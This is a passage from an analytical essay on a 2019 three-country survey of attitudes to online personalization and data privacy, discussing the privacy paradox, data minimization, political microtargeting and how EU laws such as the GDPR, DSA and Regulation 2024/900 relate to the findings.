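A third possibility is resignation. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite a European survey in which 58% agreed that they had no alternative to providing personal information if they wanted products or services. People who feel this way might call a service acceptable simply because they are used to it. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* rejects resignation as the explanation for its own results, but that does not rule out resignation in 2019. On balance, the evidence best fits an explanation based mainly on conflicting values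 and partly on people not having thought about the specific kinds of data involved.

### How is this different from the privacy paradox?

The survey measured both the privacy paradox and the acceptability gap. The privacy paradox is the mismatch between people's stated concern for privacy and what they do to protect it. The acceptability gap is a difference between two attitudes, so a person can have it without doing anything.

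In each country, 81% or 82% of respondents were concerned about their data privacy, while 20% of Germans, 24% of Britons and 17% of Americans used no privacy tools. In the German report, Kozyreva and colleagues concluded that people's behavior did not reflect their concern. They softened this conclusion in the final article, where they described a moderate tendency for people who were more concerned to use privacy tools and change their settings. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found a modest relation of the same kind.

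The softer reading is better because the 82% figure combines people who were "very concerned" with those who were "somewhat concerned". Only 35% of Germans, 33% of Britons and 44% of Americans were very concerned. There is little paradox in being somewhat concerned and using an ad blocker. In Germany, 88% had used a privacy tool or checked a privacy setting. In the German report, 45% had checked or changed their Facebook privacy settings, but that figure includes people who didn't use Facebook. Among those who did, it was 59%.

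These answers are all self-reported, and people may remember adjusting a setting they only looked at. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* used actual behavior and found the opposite relation, in which people who worried more also shared more data. Both results could be true, because a person who uses many digital services has more reason to worry, more settings to adjust and more requests for data to approve.

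Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that the paradox and the gap may both arise because the online environment lacks simple tools for protecting data. This explains the paradox well, since confusing settings can stop a worried person from acting, but it explains the gap less well, because people don't need privacy tools to rate something "somewhat acceptable" in a survey. Poor tools could still contribute to the gap indirectly if people object to data collection partly because they cannot control it. The low autonomy ratings for inferred personalization in *PRISM-X* make that plausible, but the 2019 survey had no question about control.

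## What do the findings imply for regulating algorithms?

Kozyreva and colleagues ended their article with advice for platforms and lawmakers. They want personalization to use less personal data, be transparent and easy to adjust, and stay out of political advertising. They also want the law to treat privacy as a public good. Most of this advice is based partly on the survey's findings, but it also depends on assumptions that the survey did not test.

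### Less data and more control

The acceptability gap is an argument for using less data. People who like a service but dislike its data collection would presumably prefer a version that collects less, as long as it still works. The team cites two studies as evidence that services can work with less data. *Exploring Recommendations Under User-Controlled Data Filtering* (Wen and colleagues, 2018) examines recommendations when users control which of their data a system may use. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) measures how much worse recommendations become when algorithms have less data about each user.

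The result Biega and colleagues report is more mixed than the citation suggests. Average quality did not have to fall much, but some users could lose more than others. If a film service deletes most of its viewing records and its recommendations get 1% worse on average, they might be 1% worse for everyone, or 20% worse for one user in twenty and unchanged for the rest. Data minimization allows a company to keep the data it needs for its purpose, so how much it can keep depends on how that purpose is defined. The company can delete a lot if the purpose is good recommendations on average, but if the purpose is good recommendations for every user, it can argue for keeping more data about people with unusual tastes. The 2019 survey had no question about how much quality people would give up for privacy.

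The advice to make personalization adjustable follows from how much people disagreed. In Great Britain, 54% accepted the recording of likes and shares, so any uniform rule would go against the wishes of nearly half the population. A setting lets each person decide, but between 19% and 24% of respondents, depending on the country, had used none of the privacy settings on the team's list in the past year, so the default matters a lot. The survey could help regulators choose one. For example, most Germans rejected the recording of their location history, which is a good reason to have it switched off until the user turns it on.

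### Privacy as a public good

Settings cannot protect people from what others reveal about them. When someone lets an app read their address book, the company also learns about people who never agreed to share their data. It can use such data to infer facts about people who do not use the service, which researchers call building "shadow profiles".

A simple calculation shows how little one person's caution can achieve. Suppose someone has 30 acquaintances, and each has an independent 10% chance of sharing their contacts with a company. The chance that at least one of them does so is

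$$1-(1-0.10)^{30}\approx 0.96$$

Bringing this down to 50% would require lowering the chance for each acquaintance to about 2%. The cautious person cannot do that alone, so Kozyreva and colleagues want the law to protect citizens as a group.

This argument comes from other research, because the survey had no question about data that reveal things about other people. The closest item was the record of whom a person communicates with and how often, which always describes at least two people. Majorities in all three countries rejected its use, but they may have been thinking only of their own privacy.

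### From attitudes to laws

Kozyreva and colleagues conclude that rules on data privacy and political advertising would probably find support among voters of all political leanings. They reason that people object to the practices these rules would target, and that the objection is much the same on the left and the right.

For political messages, the first premise holds in Germany and Great Britain but is doubtful in the United States. Even in Germany and Great Britain, opposition was fairly mild, and mild disapproval rarely decides how people vote. The second premise is roughly right, although the survey could have missed moderate differences.

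The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker, because the team asked what was acceptable, not what should be illegal. A person can dislike personalized campaign ads and still not want the government to regulate political speech. People on the left and right can share a complaint but want different remedies, such as breaking up large companies or leaving the matter to competition. The questions also didn't mention any costs, such as having to pay for a service that is now free.

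A regulator who treated public objection to targeted political ads as support for a ban could greatly overestimate that support. In the 2020 Pew survey that Bon and colleagues cite, 77% of Americans objected to campaign ads based on their online activity, but according to the title of Pew's article, only 54% said that social media companies should not allow any political ads. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a ban on all political ads goes much further than a ban on targeting. The survey question also concerned a company rule, not a law.

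Some evidence suggests that people support intervention in general. *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky et al., 2026), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites several surveys in which people in Europe and the United States largely approved of platforms acting against misinformation and hate speech. But people could easily want platforms to remove harmful posts without wanting limits on the use of personal data, or vice versa.

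### Should political microtargeting be banned?

The case for banning political microtargeting has to rest mainly on the harm the practice does, though popular support can make a ban easier to pass. In 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's independent data protection authority, called for a ban, and a 2020 bill in the US Congress would have introduced one.

Supporters of a ban worry that a campaign can make different promises to different voters without opponents or journalists noticing. It can also try to discourage people from voting. Kozyreva and colleagues mention the accusation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign used Facebook ads to deter 3.5 million Black Americans from voting. They also mention that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted ads on divisive topics by ethnicity. Even a campaign with no such intentions may ignore people who seldom vote, because with better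 data it can tell that contacting them is a poor use of money. Parties may also come to depend on the companies that sell them access to data.

Bon and colleagues reply that a complete ban would be disproportionate. In their surveys, acceptance varied widely with the kind of information a campaign used, so they want the rules to vary with it too. They also see possible benefits of microtargeting. In one field experiment they cite, targeted ads made people more likely to vote for the party that placed the ads. Another study found that microtargeting increased political interest, depending on age, but that people who noticed it trusted democracy less.

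Bon and colleagues make their most original argument about minority voters, who were more accepting of most kinds of targeting, including by ethnicity. They suggest that these voters may have had better experiences of such contact, and that a ban could reduce mobilization among groups that are hard to reach through broadcasting. This is plausible but speculative, because the surveys measured acceptance of targeting, not its effect on turnout. Campaigns can also use the same ethnic data to discourage people from voting, as one was accused of doing in 2016.

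Public acceptance of a kind of data is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. People are most willing to let campaigns use their political views, which help a party find its supporters. But a campaign can use the same information just as easily to find its opponents' supporters and try to discourage them. A rule based on public acceptance would permit the data best suited to that purpose. If a rule instead listed forbidden kinds of data, such as ethnicity, a campaign could often still reach a similar audience by choosing certain neighborhoods or musical tastes.

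The stakes are uncertain. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe political microtargeting as loosely applied in practice, with limited but replicable effects. A ban would therefore prevent less manipulation than its supporters hope and reduce mobilization less than Bon and colleagues fear. The best compromise may be to allow targeting only for people who have explicitly agreed to it. This would respect the large minority who find it acceptable and stop campaigns from secretly targeting people without their consent.

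### What the law requires

EU law has moved a long way toward the team's recommendations. The main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. The GDPR has applied since 2018, the DSA has applied in full since 2024, and most of Regulation 2024/900 has applied since October 2025.

| Recommendation | EU rule | What it leaves open |
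|---|---|---|
| Use less personal data | The GDPR limits companies to the data necessary for a stated purpose | How much data personalization needs |
| Make personalization transparent | The DSA requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use | Whether users read or understand the explanation |
| Make it easy to adjust | The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender system without profiling | Finer choices, such as allowing viewing history but not location |
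| Keep it out of political advertising | Regulation 2024/900 requires explicit consent for targeting with personal data and forbids profiling with sensitive data | Targeting of people who consent, and the ranking of ordinary posts |
| Treat privacy as a public good | The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society | Liability for harm to society |

The Germans and Britons who objected to data collection in 2019 were already living under the GDPR's data minimization rule, but it was not being applied strictly. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this in October 2024, when it ruled that a social network may not use for advertising all the personal data it holds, without limits on time or type. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one that would narrow what counts as personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus,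 a package meant to simplify digital law. That amendment would take the law further from what most respondents seemed to want.

The DSA also prohibits platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, or any profiling-based ads to users they know to be minors. Sensitive data are the GDPR's special categories, which include ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The public would draw up a different list, since people in 2019 objected more to the use of household income, which is not a special category, than to the use of religious views or sexual orientation. The legal list differs for a good reason, as it protects people from discrimination as well as discomfort. But a law that follows it will still permit some of the practices people dislike most.

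Regulation 2024/900 is close to the compromise based on consent. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if the data came from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising. Even then, the regulation forbids profiling with sensitive data, including political opinions. These rules are much stricter than Bon and colleagues would like, particularly on political views.

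Google and Meta, the two biggest sellers of online ads, responded to the regulation by no longer accepting political ads in the EU from autumn 2025. Parties can still publish ordinary posts on platforms such as Meta's Facebook and Instagram, where personalized feeds determine who sees them. Some of the targeting has therefore probably moved from the campaign's ad manager to the platform's recommendation algorithm, although how much is hard to measure. Even before the regulation, campaigns did not fully control who saw their ads. Kozyreva and colleagues cite research showing that Facebook's pricing favored ads that matched a user's interests, which gave campaigns an incentive to address people who already agreed with them.

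Advertising rules cannot solve this problem. Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that EU law still does not address platforms' wider control over what people see. They also point to weak enforcement. The DSA bans "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure users into choices they did not intend, but these remain widespread, and a right to switch off personalization helps users little if the platform hides the setting.

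The rules are looser outside the EU. Great Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit, including data minimization, but neither the DSA nor Regulation 2024/900 applies there. British law requires online campaign material to name its promoter, but this requirement does not limit whom the material can target. The United States has long relied on state privacy laws and federal rules for particular sectors, and the 2020 bill against political microtargeting never passed. Voluntary restraint by companies has not been a dependable substitute. Twitter, now X, banned political ads in 2019 but allowed them again in the United States in 2023, after a change of ownership.

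There is no sign that the survey influenced any of these laws. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, five months before the final article appeared.

### What boosting can add

Hertwig's research suggests another approach: making people better at recognizing manipulation. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), with Hertwig as a coauthor, tested this in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*. In two online experiments with 828 participants, some people filled in a short questionnaire about an aspect of their personality, then judged which ads were aimed at people like them. Filling in the questionnaire improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points. Reading a description of the personality trait did not help, so people seem to have needed to think about themselves.

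An extravert who has done this exercise may notice that an ad full of parties is aimed at her extraversion. She can still buy the product, but she is better able to decide whether to. The exercise doesn't require agreement about which ads are acceptable, and it could be useful in countries with weak laws. However, it doesn't limit data collection, because the advertiser already has her data by the time she recognizes the ad. Detection was also measured in an experiment where people were looking for targeted ads, which most people don't do when scrolling through a feed.

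Regulation can make up for some of these limits by restricting what companies collect and requiring them to provide the information people need to use their skills. Regulation 2024/900, for example, requires political ads to carry a label and information about any targeting. Someone who knows her own traits and can see why she received an ad has a much easier task than someone who has to guess.

### From personal data to business models

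Four of the survey's five authors, including Hertwig, were among the twelve people who wrote *Fractured Reality* for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It came out in April 2026 and does not necessarily represent the Commission's position. *Fractured Reality* cites the 2019 survey once, for the finding that people welcome personalized entertainment but only partly accept personalized politics, and does not mention the acceptability gap.

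Their diagnosis has shifted since 2021, when the survey article focused on personal data and on what users could control. Scharfbillig and colleagues put most of the blame on a business model in which platforms earn money by holding people's attention and selling ads. They still recommend boosts and want platforms to give users free tools for managing their attention. But they describe the effects of measures aimed at individuals as modest and warn against holding users responsible for problems that platforms create.

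One of their main proposals is to let users choose their recommendation algorithm. Under an "in situ data right", users could run another company's algorithm where the platform already stores their data. This would give people a much finer choice than the DSA's option of a feed without profiling. Someone might pick an algorithm that personalizes music but not news, which is close to what many Germans and Britons seemed to want in 2019. However, it would not reduce data collection, and it would let another company's program use the data. Choosing the algorithm might not reassure people who object to having their location recorded.

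Another proposal is a tax on digital advertising that rises with a company's size. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a plan by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for a 50% tax on digital ad revenue above $500 million. A platform with $2 billion in ad revenue would owe $750 million, while one with $400 million would owe nothing. The tax is meant to push large platforms toward subscriptions, which would give them less reason to track people. But subscription services also record what their customers watch to recommend more of it, so data minimization would still be necessary. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that some people could not afford to subscribe to every service they use.

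They also recommend public online spaces that do not depend on advertising, and European infrastructure that foreign companies cannot control. These proposals address a broader concern than privacy. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Spotlight 2026* (2026), Hertwig called the loss of a shared reality "one of the greatest threats to democratic societies".

He has been more cautious about the evidence on digital media as a whole. In a January 2026 podcast, summarized in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Die Zeit* (2026), he said that digital media help people find information and take part in politics, but studies also link them to polarization and distrust. He added that these effects are hard to study because platforms give researchers limited insight into their algorithms. The same obstacle makes it hard to tell whether the new laws are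 working. Scharfbillig and colleagues propose a European research center, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, to study platforms on an industrial scale.
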